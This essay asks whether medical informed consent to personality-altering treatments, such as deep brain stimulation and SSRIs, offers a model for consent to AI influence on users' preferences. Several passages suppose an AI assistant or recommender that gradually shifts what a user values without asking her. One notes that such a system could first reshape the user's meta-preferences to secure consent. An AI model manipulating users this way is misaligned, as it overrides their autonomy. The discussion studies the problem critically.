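# Prior consent to personality-altering medical treatments as a model for AI influence

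## What does it mean to consent beforehand to a change in yourself?

Prior consent is agreement that a person gives before a treatment or influence begins, when she knows what it involves and is free to refuse. Medicine relies on it, including for treatments that can change a patient's personality, values or beliefs. Conversational AI systems can also change what their users want, and one proposal is to require them to get users' consent first, as medicine does.

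Suppose a woman who resents answering work email at midnight asks an AI assistant to help her care less about her job. She wants her priorities to change through some weeks of conversation, rather than just a template for turning down meetings. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) includes counselling, companionship and help with choosing life goals among the roles that assistants could take on, so her request is plausible.

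Using an AI to care less about work resembles a course of medical treatment. The AI helps bring about the change in ways the user can't fully follow, and its developers probably know more than she does about how it tends to affect people. As a side effect, she may also start caring less about her colleagues or the promotion she wanted. The closest similarity is to treatments that alter personality, because she will judge her decision by priorities that the process gave her, whereas a patient who finishes a course of antibiotics wants roughly what she wanted before.

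In a second version of the case, she asks only for help with drafting emails, but the assistant keeps making small remarks about rest and boundaries. A year later, these remarks have left her in the same state of mind as in the first version, caring just as little about her job. If something has gone wrong, it is that nobody asked her whether she wanted to change in this way.

### The components of informed consent

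Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, lists five components of informed consent that legal, medical and philosophical writers commonly use. Competence means that the patient is able to make the decision. Disclosure means that the doctor tells the patient what the treatment involves, and understanding means that the patient grasps this information. Voluntariness means that nobody forces or manipulates the patient into the choice. Authorisation, or consent in the narrow sense, means that the patient says yes, knowing that this gives permission.

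Disclosure and understanding, both components of consent, can occur separately. A surgeon who needs an operation in her own specialty understands it without any disclosure, while a frightened patient can hear a full disclosure and understand none of it. Jacobs also points out that people consent to a treatment under a description, so someone who agrees to it in one wording might refuse it in blunter words, or after hearing what its side effects feel like. This matters for software because "a more personal experience" and "a system that will gradually change what you enjoy" could describe the same feature.

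Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, distinguish two senses of the term. In the first, a person autonomously authorises something, which means she permits it intentionally, with substantial understanding and without being controlled by others. In the second, she gives an approval that satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form. Either can exist without the other. A thoughtful fifteen-year-old may autonomously authorise a treatment although the rules do not recognise her consent, and an adult may sign a form she has not read. In a 1982 survey of American physicians that Beauchamp and Faden cite, only 26 percent mentioned the patient's permission or agreement when describing informed consent. Most seemed to think it meant explaining things. The survey is old, but the same confusion can easily arise online, where clicking a terms-of-service box satisfies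 an institutional rule but shows very little about what the user understood.

Writers also disagree on how much outside influence a voluntary decision allows. Beauchamp and Faden require a "substantial absence of control by others", which leaves room for a doctor's recommendation. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, a systematic review of medical research, defines a voluntary decision more strictly, as one made without coercion or persuasion. By that definition, an assistant that persuades its user to accept more of its influence makes the consent involuntary. By Beauchamp and Faden's, the consent is involuntary only if the persuasion amounted to control, so someone has to decide when persuasion becomes control.

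### Material information

Doctors can't disclose everything, so the law requires them to disclose what is material, meaning the facts that would matter to the particular patient's decision. In Jacobs's example, a risk of infertility is material, but the gauge of the needle used to draw blood is not.

The UK Supreme Court gave the leading British statement of the test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a risk of around 9–10 percent that her baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not warn her, and had a policy of not telling patients about this risk because she believed they would ask for caesarean sections. The baby suffered an injury that a caesarean would have avoided. The lower courts had concentrated on the chance of a grave injury to the baby, which was small. The justices held that the obstetrician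 should have disclosed the larger risk of the shoulders sticking and discussed a caesarean.

The justices held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this particular patient would. Percentages cannot settle whether a risk is material, because a small chance of a life-changing outcome may matter more to a patient than a large chance of a minor one. The justices said that doctors must have a dialogue with their patients, which requires more than "bombarding the patient with technical information" or collecting a signature. They allowed exceptions for emergencies, for patients who prefer not to know, and for disclosures that would seriously harm the patient's health, but this last exception does not allow a doctor to steer a patient away from a choice the doctor thinks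 unwise.

*Montgomery* concerned physical injury, not a change in what someone cares about. Jacobs argues that such a change would still count as material on any plausible account of the term. This seems right, because few facts matter more to a decision than the fact that it may change the values behind it. The part of the test concerned with the particular patient could also be demanding for AI developers. A doctor may know a patient from a few short appointments, but a developer whose assistant has stored months of someone's conversations has far better grounds for knowing what she would mind losing.

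### Capacity

In England and Wales, the law calls competence "capacity" and defines it by statute. Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person making a decision must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, and communicate the decision. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way and of not deciding. The standard is deliberately modest. A person need only retain the information for a short period, and she can rely on simple language or pictures to understand it.

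Section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also requires that the inability to make a decision come from an impairment of the mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it functions, which may be temporary. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes a two-stage enquiry in which an assessor first asks whether the patient can make the decision and considers the cause only if the patient cannot. The law presumes capacity in people over 16 and requires a separate assessment for each decision, so a patient may have capacity for a simple choice but not a complicated one. The assessor must conclude that the patient either has capacity or lacks it, even though the underlying abilities come in degrees.

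Meier and D'Sa distinguish treatments that move a patient above or below the threshold of capacity from treatments that leave capacity intact but change which option the patient picks. A capacity assessment detects only the first kind of change, which limits its use here. The woman whose assistant has spent a year loosening her attachment to her job would pass easily, because she can still understand, remember and weigh information and communicate a decision, and ordinary persuasion is not an impairment of the brain.

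### Two functions of consent

Jacobs separates two functions of informed consent, and much of what follows depends on keeping them apart.

One function of consent is to permit what would otherwise be a trespass. It lets others into a person's protected sphere of body, property and private life for a stated purpose. This distinguishes surgery from battery, and a dinner guest from an intruder. Quite minimal consent can be enough. A customer who orders champagne in a club without asking the price has agreed to pay for it, and a drunk first-time gambler who stakes his savings on one spin of roulette has agreed to lose them. Medicine requires more because the doctor knows so much more than the patient and the rights at stake are so important.

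The other function is to help the patient choose what fits her values. If a woman who badly wants children accepts a treatment without knowing it will probably make her sterile, the process has failed her even though she signed the form. This function requires more understanding than permission does, because the patient has to picture the outcomes and compare them with what she cares about. Jacobs thinks that consent to psychedelic therapy can serve the permission function but not this one, because the therapy may be a transformative experience. The philosopher L. A. Paul uses that term for an experience that a person cannot imagine beforehand and that changes her values.

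Valid consent has to meet all five conditions, but the requirements for a binding refusal are much weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the example of a patient who turns down safe, useful and urgent surgery because he has misunderstood the facts. His choice does not serve his values, but doctors still may not force the surgery on him.

It is unclear whether the permission function applies to AI influence, because an assistant that only talks touches nobody's body. The same encyclopedia entry compares a testicular examination without consent, which is a serious wrong, with a doctor looking closely at a mole on a patient's cheek from across the desk without consent, which may not be wrong at all. Neither does much to the patient's power to run his own life, which suggests that the need for permission depends more on bodily intrusion than on effects on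 agency. However, Lady Hale wrote in *Montgomery* that the law of negligence protects a person's "physical and psychiatric integrity", though it would be a long stretch to apply that phrase to a change of priorities that involves no illness. If talk is not a trespass, the argument for asking users first has to rest mainly on helping them choose changes that fit their values, which is the harder function to satisfy.

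### Three treatments that can change the patient

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and a stimulator under the skin of the chest, which then delivers a continuous current. Doctors mostly use it to treat movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease when other treatments have failed. Researchers have not settled how it works. One hypothesis is that the current quiets the neurons near the electrode much as a small lesion would, but only while it flows. Doctors can switch the device off at any time, and most of the effects then fade, in some cases over a period of up to a few hours. Scar tissue around the electrode is probably permanent, and Meier and D'Sa say minor lasting changes in the brain are also possible.

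Patients usually take antidepressants every day, often for months or years, to treat depression and anxiety. The most familiar group, the selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, leaves more of the signalling chemical serotonin available between nerve cells, and improvement generally takes weeks. Stopping the drug does not reverse its effects immediately. Meier and D'Sa report that psychoactive drugs in general have half-lives (the time the body needs to clear half of the drug) of a few hours to several weeks, that stopping can bring on withdrawal symptoms, and that some changes in the brain may outlast the drug.

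Psychedelic therapy combines a drug such as psilocybin or LSD with psychotherapy before, during and after the session. The drug wears off within about a day, but Jacobs cites changes in patients' lives that researchers still found four and a half years after treatment. Because the change happens quickly, the patient has little chance to stop halfway, and no device or tapering schedule would undo a new outlook.

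Whether an AI system is more like brain stimulation or psychedelic therapy is an empirical question. Closing an app ends the conversation, just as switching off a stimulator ends the current. Brain stimulation would be the right comparison if the user's old priorities then came back within hours, and psychedelic therapy would be closer if they stayed changed.

### Preference shifts and the proposed test

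*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that makes a person like or dislike something. In this report, a preference shift is a change in what a person wants or values that a treatment or an AI system has caused. The paper traces such changes to what people do, what they are able to do, and the environment in which they choose. People do what they like, but they also come to like what they are used to doing. A music service designed only to change what someone clicks on can therefore change her taste unintentionally.

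A meta-preference is a preference about preferences. It may concern which preferences to have, as when someone enjoys a film but wishes she didn't. It may also concern how preferences change. Someone might be glad to learn to like opera from a friend but angry to acquire the taste from subliminal messages. Franklin and colleagues treat the second kind separately, as preference-change preferences, but this section uses "meta-preference" for both. They caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A smoker's faint wish that he didn't enjoy cigarettes, for example, does not entitle anyone to remove the enjoyment.

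Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, turn prior consent into a procedure. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out on a cuisine. A recommender system would serve him better by changing his taste than by preserving it. The cause of such a change doesn't show whether it is welcome or manipulative, so the system needs information about which preferences the user wants to have. If it could predict how an item would change him, it could ask him before showing it.

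The test that the rest of the argument examines generalises this idea:

> A preference shift caused by an AI system is acceptable only if the person, informed and free, agreed to it beforehand.

"Only if" makes agreement necessary but does not settle whether it is enough. A user might agree to a change that harms her children, and passing the test would not make that change acceptable. The test also needs to exclude minor changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy limits the medical consent requirement to substantial interventions, and without a similar limit, even a song recommendation would need consent.

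A rival standard has the practical advantage that nobody has to answer any questions. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on past user data to predict how a recommender would change people's preferences, then penalise shifts that fall outside a region they call safe. One candidate for that region is the way users would have changed without interference from the system. But the midnight emailer would have gone on caring about work if left alone, so this standard would wrongly count the help she asked for as a deviation. Ashton and Franklin make the same objection more generally, pointing out that some users like the shift.

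Their proposal has two weaknesses, which they acknowledge. First, it works only if the system can foresee the shift, because otherwise it has nothing definite to ask consent for. Film classification, their everyday model, tells viewers what a film contains but not how it will affect them. The second weakness is harder to fix. Meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they can change, so a system could influence a user's meta-preferences first and then obtain sincere consent.

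### Agreement before, during and after

People often use "consent" for agreement given at three different times, without distinguishing them. The test requires prior consent. The midnight emailer gives it if, before the conversations start, she knows roughly what they may do to her priorities and could say no without penalty.

Repeat consent means asking again at set points while the influence continues. Medicine already works partly this way. *Evaluating the quality of informed consent and contemporary clinical practices*, a study of doctors in South Africa, describes consent as a conversation that lasts throughout care, in which the patient can withdraw at any time and an unapproved change of circumstances can void the original agreement. Long-term psychotherapy is the most useful precedent. Neither therapist nor client knows at the outset where the sessions will lead, so the therapist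 discloses what matters as it comes up and the client can leave. Jacobs doubts that this fully solves the problem even in therapy, because by the time a client has something to assess, the therapy may already have changed how she assesses it, and she may no longer want to go back. An assistant that works over months can at least ask again, which is not possible with a single psychedelic session.

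Retrospective endorsement is approval given after the change. It is the easiest of the three to collect and the weakest as evidence, because the change may have produced the approval. If the emailer says after six months that she is happier, that is some evidence, but she would say the same if the process had quietly made her indifferent to her old ambitions. Whether her earlier or later judgement should prevail when the two conflict is a separate dispute. Retrospective endorsement cannot replace permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that reliable algorithms or large language models will predict that a patient who refuses an intervention would be glad to have had it. Under present medical rules, his refusal would still stand even if the prediction were right.

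## What do patients report after deep brain stimulation?

Many people with brain stimulators have told researchers that, looking back, they endorse the treatment, and some have said they regret it. They agreed to surgery to control a tremor or a crippling compulsion, and some later described changes in their temper, sex drive or interests. Their accounts are therefore useful evidence of how people judge a change in their preferences when they consented to the treatment that caused it.

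### How the current can change behaviour

In Parkinson's disease, surgeons usually place the electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, which helps to control movement. Parts of it also connect to circuits for emotion and motivation, so current meant for the movement circuits can reach those too. In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which can fill a patient's day with intrusive thoughts and repeated rituals, the treatment is meant to change how the patient feels and behaves. For *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 OCD patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system.

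Stimulation can act quickly. One of the 18, whom the researchers call Adrian, had changed so completely a few minutes after the stimulator was turned on that somebody in the room pointed it out to him. He hadn't noticed. Another patient suddenly wanted sex all the time, and felt as if the desire belonged to someone standing next to her. It went away when her therapist adjusted the settings. Because the desire changed with the settings, her case is better evidence that stimulation caused the change than most group comparisons are.

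Doctors have also reported gambling problems and mania after surgery. One Parkinson's patient chose to live with the mania. Clinicians on de Haan's team had the impression that higher voltages make patients more impulsive, but they had not tested this. Somma, Esposito and colleagues assessed patients before surgery and a year afterwards, and in *Psychiatric Symptoms in Parkinson’s Disease Patients* (2022) they emphasize the position of the electrode rather than the total energy it delivers.

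### Illness, medication and recovery

Most changes are harder to attribute to the stimulation than a sudden change in sex drive, because Parkinson's disease itself changes people. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* (2019), by Kubu and her colleagues, explains that the disease affects brain regions involved in emotion, motivation, inhibition and judgement, and that patients often develop depression, anxiety or apathy, although James Parkinson thought it left the senses and intellect uninjured. Someone who loses interest in his friends a year after surgery might have lost it anyway.

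Doctors typically lower the dose of dopamine drugs after implanting a stimulator in a Parkinson's patient. These drugs encourage exploration and novelty seeking. Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* that the lower dose may partly explain why patients become less outgoing.

Their own data raise a further doubt about whether stimulation causes these changes. They gave a personality questionnaire to 17 patients with stimulators and to 15 others who instead received the drug levodopa through a pump into the intestine. In the stimulator group, 11 patients thought they had become less conscientious, and 11 thought they had become more neurotic, meaning more anxious and emotionally unstable. In the pump group, 10 thought they had become less conscientious and 8 more neurotic. The groups differed in age and in time since treatment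 began, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of stimulation. But worsening disease could account for a lot of what both groups noticed.

Recovery can also look like a new personality. The OCD patients received cognitive behavioural therapy along with the stimulation, and a large drop in anxiety from any cause might turn someone who used to sit silently at birthday parties into the person who does most of the talking. The only one of the 18 who saw no change in himself was a man the treatment had barely helped. De Haan and colleagues wonder whether OCD can be relieved without changing the patient's personality.

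Expectation may play a part too, since these patients go through an unusual procedure under close attention from specialists. In one randomised trial for severe depression, 3 of 15 patients improved substantially after 16 weeks of real stimulation, compared with 2 of 14 whose stimulators delivered no current. Another depression trial found a difference between real and sham stimulation. Neither trial measured personality, but both are reasons not to attribute every change after the operation to the stimulation.

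### Losing oneself and finding oneself again

*Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease* (2006) is the study that most worried ethicists. Schüpbach and colleagues repeatedly interviewed 29 patients about their personal, marital and working lives. De Haan and colleagues, who compare the study with their own work, report that 19 of the 29 felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery that had restored their movement. "I don't feel like myself anymore," one said. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, quotes two more remarks from the 2006 paper, "I feel like a robot" and "I feel like an electric doll."

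Patients in that study also became more talkative, impatient and irritable, and expressed their opinions more freely. Some felt this strangeness along with serious apathy. Many were so used to disability that at first they did not dare to trust their recovered bodies, which suggests that some of the strangeness came from changes in their bodies, not in their character.

Thirteen of the 18 OCD patients reported the opposite, saying they had become more themselves. Four said they had not changed as people, and one felt less herself. A patient the researchers call Lea said her compulsions used to stand in front of her; she still had them, but Lea was now in the foreground. One man's older sister told him she could see the cheerful, mischievous boy she remembered. The woman who felt less herself was the one whose sex drive had needed correcting. Even after that adjustment, she had a short temper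 and could no longer do several things at once. A therapist who had known her since she was 15 agreed that this was unlike her.

The researchers chose these 18 for variety, sometimes on a therapist's recommendation, so "13 out of 18" is not a success rate. The contrast with the Parkinson's patients still makes sense, because people with OCD have surgery to think and feel differently, while people with Parkinson's mainly want to move better. Both groups became less inhibited, which is a relief to someone who was too anxious to speak but may be a nuisance in someone who wasn't.

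Some patients disliked a change and still considered it their own. Janet, another pseudonym, was glad to lose most of her symptoms, but she could no longer concentrate on a magazine and had lost her creativity in painting. She stood up for herself more, lost friends over it, and cared less about helping people. She thought the new version was probably the real her and that OCD had made her adapt too much to others. Her answer complicates any test that relies on approval after the fact, because a patient can recognise herself in who she has become without liking all of it.

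De Haan and colleagues conclude that their patients changed in how they acted towards other people, not in their convictions or moral outlook. If so, stimulation for OCD mostly let patients act on preferences they already had. That fits the man who began voicing opinions he had always held, but it fits Janet less well, since valuing a friendship less than her own feelings looks like a change in what she cares about. Shahmoon, Smith and Jahanshahi's *The Lived Experiences of Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (2019) also reports "a new appraisal of values and the future" among the ten men interviewed. The men did reappraise their values, even if they were responding to relief from a disabling illness, as people often do.

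Patients had few ways to check whether the changes reflected who they really were. Nine of the OCD patients compared themselves with how they had been before the illness, which is difficult for someone like Adrian, whose compulsions began at 13. Several asked the people who had known them longest. Adrian noticed some of his father's habits in himself and took them as a sign of who he was genetically meant to be. One woman relied on whether she felt good about her new behaviour, but as with any retrospective endorsement, the treatment may have influenced that feeling.

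### Did the ethicists get ahead of the evidence?

Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, argued that the belief in such changes had become "an unchallenged narrative" among ethicists. They reviewed more than 1,535 articles and found that a growing theoretical literature rested on little primary research. Ethicists on their side of the dispute add that influential papers keep citing the same few studies and misinterpret them, treating patients' trouble returning to ordinary life as an effect of stimulation on personality. The second point has good support, because Agid, Schüpbach and their co-workers, who had seen the distressed Parkinson's patients themselves, attributed the patients' social difficulties to re-entering family and working life, not directly to altered personalities.

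The imbalance persists. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 77 publications from 2014 to 2024. Of these, 65 were opinion pieces, commentaries or literature reviews, 10 were interview studies and 2 contained original quantitative data. The review searched for papers that discuss ethics, so a surplus of opinion was to be expected. Still, in September 2026 Richter was quoting the robot and electric doll remarks that patients made twenty years earlier. He does warn that patients and researchers may mean different things by a word like "autonomy", and he notes that two ethicists drew different conclusions from one patient's case.

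Overstating the risk of personality change can do harm. A patient might refuse an operation that would steady her hands because she has read that it will turn her into someone else, and that choice would be badly informed too.

In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) replied that Gilbert and colleagues had weakened the claim that deep brain stimulation changes personality, but had not refuted it. They accepted that ethical claims should match the evidence, but pointed out that these changes are hard to investigate and that some trial designs are better suited to studying them than others. A shortage of studies is a poor reason to conclude that nothing happens. In *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders*, Cyron (2016) had already called it futile to deny such effects. He noted that doctors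 reported confusion and hallucinations in one of the first patients as early as 1995, though large series from experienced centres tend to show milder effects. In *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) reviewed the quantitative and interview research and identified the lack of randomised trials as a general weakness.

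The most informative study since then is *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), which recruited nearly every eligible Parkinson's patient approved for surgery at the Cleveland Clinic over about two years. Before the operation, each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Most of the answers concerned positive emotion, such as humour, optimism or friendliness. The patient and a care partner, usually a spouse, rated how strongly the patient showed each characteristic before surgery and again six and twelve months later. Forty-nine pairs completed all three rounds.

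On average, both patients and their partners rated the valued characteristics as stronger after surgery. At six months, 23 of the 49 patients rated at least one characteristic clearly higher than before, and 4 rated at least one clearly lower. These gains did not correlate with improvements in movement. The researchers did not apply the usual statistical correction for running many tests because they wanted to catch any sign of harm.

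This is much better evidence than a handful of memorable quotations, partly because the researchers asked patients before surgery instead of relying on their memories of their old selves. However, the study had no comparison group of patients who went without surgery, and all its patients came from one hospital. A list of traits that people fear losing also doesn't capture much about traits they might gain, such as impulsiveness, though the researchers' overall rating of how far patients remained their old selves would catch some of these changes.

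### What happens to consent when patients' goals move?

Patients' goals for the operation also change. In *Patients' shifting goals for deep brain stimulation and informed consent*, Kubu, Frazier and colleagues (2018) asked 52 Parkinson's patients to rank the symptoms they wanted to relieve and, separately, their behavioural goals (what they wanted to be able to do). Three months after surgery, 81 percent ranked their symptom goals differently and 77 percent ranked their behavioural goals differently.

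For symptoms, the explanation is reassuring, because the more a symptom improved, the further it fell in the ranking. A patient who ranked tremor first and no longer shakes has good reason to care more about something else. Her original consent still stands, and the treatment still matches her values, because she got what she asked for.

The behavioural goals are harder to interpret. Their order did not change in step with improvement, and Kubu and colleagues infer that stimulation leaves alone the goals closest to a person's core values. That seems premature. If improvement doesn't explain why three quarters of patients reordered what they wanted to do with their lives, something else does, and without a comparison group we can't tell whether it was stimulation, a change of medication or patients simply changing their minds. It might well be the last, since swapping two goals of similar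 importance counts as a change.

Either way, the first consent becomes a weaker guide to what a patient wants as the months pass. Because stimulation goes on for years and doctors keep adjusting it, there is a practical case for asking her to consent again after a few months, when she can compare the treatment with her current goals. But if the stimulation might have changed her answers, the later ones shouldn't automatically replace the earlier ones. When Adrian's doctors tried other settings, his compulsions returned immediately. Because the effects can be reversed like this, patients can take the on/off check that Meier and D'Sa recommend, deciding once with stimulation and once without it.

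A more basic problem is that patients may not fully understand before surgery what stimulation can do. *Proceedings of the Seventh Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes research in which Parkinson's patients often hoped to improve symptoms that stimulation does not usually help, even after several members of the medical team had discussed expectations with them. Their larger reasons concerned relationships and leisure. Shaw and colleagues add that many patients recall key consent information poorly after the operation, and that desperation over worsening symptoms can lead people to overestimate the benefits.

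Patients may also hear nothing about possible changes in personality. Thomson and colleagues (2020) interviewed 11 pairs of patients and caregivers before surgery and nine months later. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, a review of such interview studies, reports that patients and caregivers seemed to have limited awareness that personality might change. Some pairs experienced such changes, while others felt that the patient's old self had returned. A possible change in character is material information, so it belongs in the conversation before surgery.

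### How often do patients and relatives disagree?

Informant reports, in which relatives or friends describe how a patient has changed, sometimes differ sharply from the patient's own account. Adrian, who was treated for OCD, was delighted with the result. He had lost about 95 percent of his compulsions, his taste in music had shifted from the Rolling Stones to Johnny Cash, and he believed he had become the man he would have been without OCD. His wife was glad that he suffered less but felt he was not the man she had married. He talked to strangers in shops, missed signs that he was annoying people, and told friends all about brain stimulation research without asking about their lives. She went out with him less. Other stimulation settings brought the compulsions back, so the couple had to choose between his illness and the strain on their marriage.

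Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Subjectively perceived personality and mood changes*, interviewed 27 Parkinson's patients and their caregivers before surgery and again between three months and a year after it. Six patients (22 percent) and ten caregivers (44 percent) thought the patient's personality had changed. Among other things, caregivers described two patients as more selfish and two as overestimating themselves, and said one was behaving like a teenager.

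Some of this gap may come from how the question was worded. The researchers first asked whether personality had changed, yes or no, and apparently asked only those who said yes to describe how. De Haan and colleagues found that an OCD patient who felt restored might answer "no, I'm myself again" or "yes, completely" and mean the same thing. A husband who thinks he is back to normal and a wife who finds him very different from last year could likewise agree on the facts.

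In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015) used standard scales with 40 patients before surgery and three months afterwards. Relatives reported that patients had become less likely to think before acting, but the patients rated themselves as unchanged on this point. Wording doesn't explain this difference. The researchers suspect that patients were less able to notice changes in their own behaviour. This would be a serious difficulty for retrospective endorsement, because the person whose approval counts would lack the information needed to give it.

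Relatives can misjudge the patient too. Many met him after the illness began, so they compare him with the sick man they knew. They may also resent a change that is good for him. For example, a partner who has spent years accommodating his compulsions may not welcome his new opinions.

In Scharfenort's small group, patients' and relatives' answers differed significantly on only one of five traits. Eight of the 17 stimulator patients thought they had become more agreeable, while some relatives thought the patient had become less so (four according to the abstract, seven according to the results section). Both sides mostly reported less extraversion and more neuroticism. These numbers should be read with caution, because patients filled in the questionnaire a median of four years after treatment began, and even a small net shift across a trait's questions counted as a change. Merner's patients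 and partners also broadly agreed. Their ratings tended to move together over the year, and each side identified four patients with a weakened characteristic. Mosley, Breakspear and colleagues (2018), in *Caregiver burden and caregiver appraisal of psychiatric symptoms*, followed 64 Parkinson's patients and their caregivers through surgery and found that stimulation did not change the burden on caregivers.

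Patients and their relatives disagree mostly about traits that affect other people, such as thoughtlessness, selfishness and helpfulness, and agree more about the qualities that patients prize. These studies don't give a reliable rate of disagreement, because most of their totals count patients and relatives separately rather than showing how many couples disagreed.

A surgeon could still honestly tell a Parkinson's patient a fair amount. In the best prospective study, about one patient in twelve lost some of a quality they had feared losing, and nearly half showed more of such a quality. Some unwelcome changes fade when doctors alter the settings, but the symptoms can then return, as Adrian's case shows. Her husband may notice changes that she doesn't. The surgeon can't yet tell her how much of any change would come from the stimulation, because the disease and the new drug doses will affect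 her too.

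## What do patients report after antidepressants?

The best-known account of an antidepressant changing someone's personality comes from *Listening to Prozac* (1993), in which the American psychiatrist Peter Kramer describes a patient he calls Tess. She grew up in poverty and suffered abuse, took charge of nine younger siblings after her father died, and made a career of turning around struggling companies. After a married man ended their long affair, she was depressed for months, and her psychologist referred her to Kramer for medication.

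Kramer started her on imipramine, an older antidepressant. After a month she was sleeping and eating normally, and she told him, "I am myself again." He wasn't satisfied, because union negotiations rattled her more than they used to and she sobbed whenever he mentioned the married man. He tried a few alternatives and then Prozac, a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI) that had just reached the American market. He hoped to restore her old self more completely.

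Two weeks after starting Prozac, Tess no longer felt weary, and she now thought she had been depressed all her life. Soon she was going on three dates a weekend. She became firmer with the union, lost patience with some old friends, moved farther from her mother than she had ever lived, and felt her "loss of seriousness" as a relief. She stopped taking the drug after about nine months and did well. Eight months after that, she called Kramer to ask for it again, saying, "I am not myself," even though she was returning to how she had been for most of her adult life.

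Tess gave prior consent both times she took Prozac, but to different things. The first time, she agreed to a more thorough treatment for depression, and neither she nor Kramer expected it to give her a new social life. Dozens of his patients later told him that the drug made them confident, although nobody had hinted that it could. The second time, she knew what Prozac did to her and asked for it while she was off it. Her approval is therefore stronger evidence than if she had only praised the drug while taking it. But she was judging her old temperament by a standard she had learned on Prozac, and before the drug she might have called the same temperament "just who I am".

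Kramer was uneasy too, and wondered whether he had given her a pill to cure "warmheartedness and progressive social beliefs", although she kept volunteering in the housing projects where she grew up. He thought a substantial minority of patients changed as she did, while others merely recovered or didn't respond at all. But he had no comparison group, and a successful, sociable woman recovering from a long depression might have changed as much without the drug. *How Anecdotes Sell Drugs*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, criticises Kramer for doing as much as anyone to popularise the idea that depression is a shortage of serotonin.

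### Did personality change, or did depression lift?

Depressed people tend to describe themselves as anxious and withdrawn. If their mood lifts, their answers to a personality questionnaire may improve even though their personality has stayed the same. *Personality change during depression treatment* (Tang, DeRubeis and colleagues, 2009) tested this possibility by randomly assigning 240 adults with moderate to severe depression to the SSRI paroxetine (120 people), a placebo (60) or cognitive therapy (60), and measuring their depression, neuroticism and extraversion.

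The placebo group is the most informative. Those patients' depression scores improved by 1.2 standard deviations, a large gain and, according to Psychiatric News' *SSRIs Produce Positive Changes in Two Personality Traits*, 75 percent of the improvement in the drug group. But their neuroticism fell by only 0.18 standard deviations and their extraversion rose by 0.08, and neither change was statistically significant. When Tang and colleagues compared patients whose depression had improved equally, those on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism as those on placebo, and 3.5 times as much in extraversion. These ratios are large partly because the placebo patients changed so little, but the difference is hard to explain by mood alone.

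After eight weeks, patients on placebo could switch to paroxetine. Their personality scores then changed much more than they had on placebo, according to *Effects on Personality May Be Mechanism of Antidepressant Effectiveness*, a summary by the US National Institute of Mental Health. These patients presumably knew they were getting the real drug, so expectation may have contributed.

Tang and colleagues also found that, once they adjusted for the change in neuroticism, paroxetine no longer had a significant advantage over placebo in relieving depression. Among patients who responded to paroxetine, those whose neuroticism had fallen further were less likely to relapse, a pattern that did not appear after cognitive therapy. The researchers concluded that SSRIs affect personality directly and that this may be part of how they relieve depression. NIMH mentions another possibility, that the drug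 acts on a third factor underlying both. Penn Today's *Antidepressants May Change Personality, Leading to Reduced Depression* notes that GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of paroxetine, helped to fund the trial.

If Tang and colleagues are right, paroxetine changes patients' temperament, and they may not be able to get relief from depression without that change. The change would then be material information for almost everyone who takes the drug, whereas a surgeon can present a change in character as a risk that most patients will avoid.

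The conclusion depends on separating neuroticism from depression, but the two overlap. *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* (2016) found that neuroticism tracked the psychological symptoms of depression much more closely than the bodily ones. Paroxetine still reduced neuroticism more than placebo did after the researchers adjusted for the psychological symptoms. On two of three symptom scales, its effect on those symptoms also remained after they adjusted for neuroticism, so each measure captures something the other misses.

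Giving the drug to people who aren't depressed is a cleaner test of its effect on personality. In *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits*, Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues (2012) gave 80 healthy people with a depressed parent or sibling either 10 milligrams of the SSRI escitalopram or a placebo every day for four weeks. The drug had no significant effect on neuroticism or extraversion. Agreeableness rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of traits tested.

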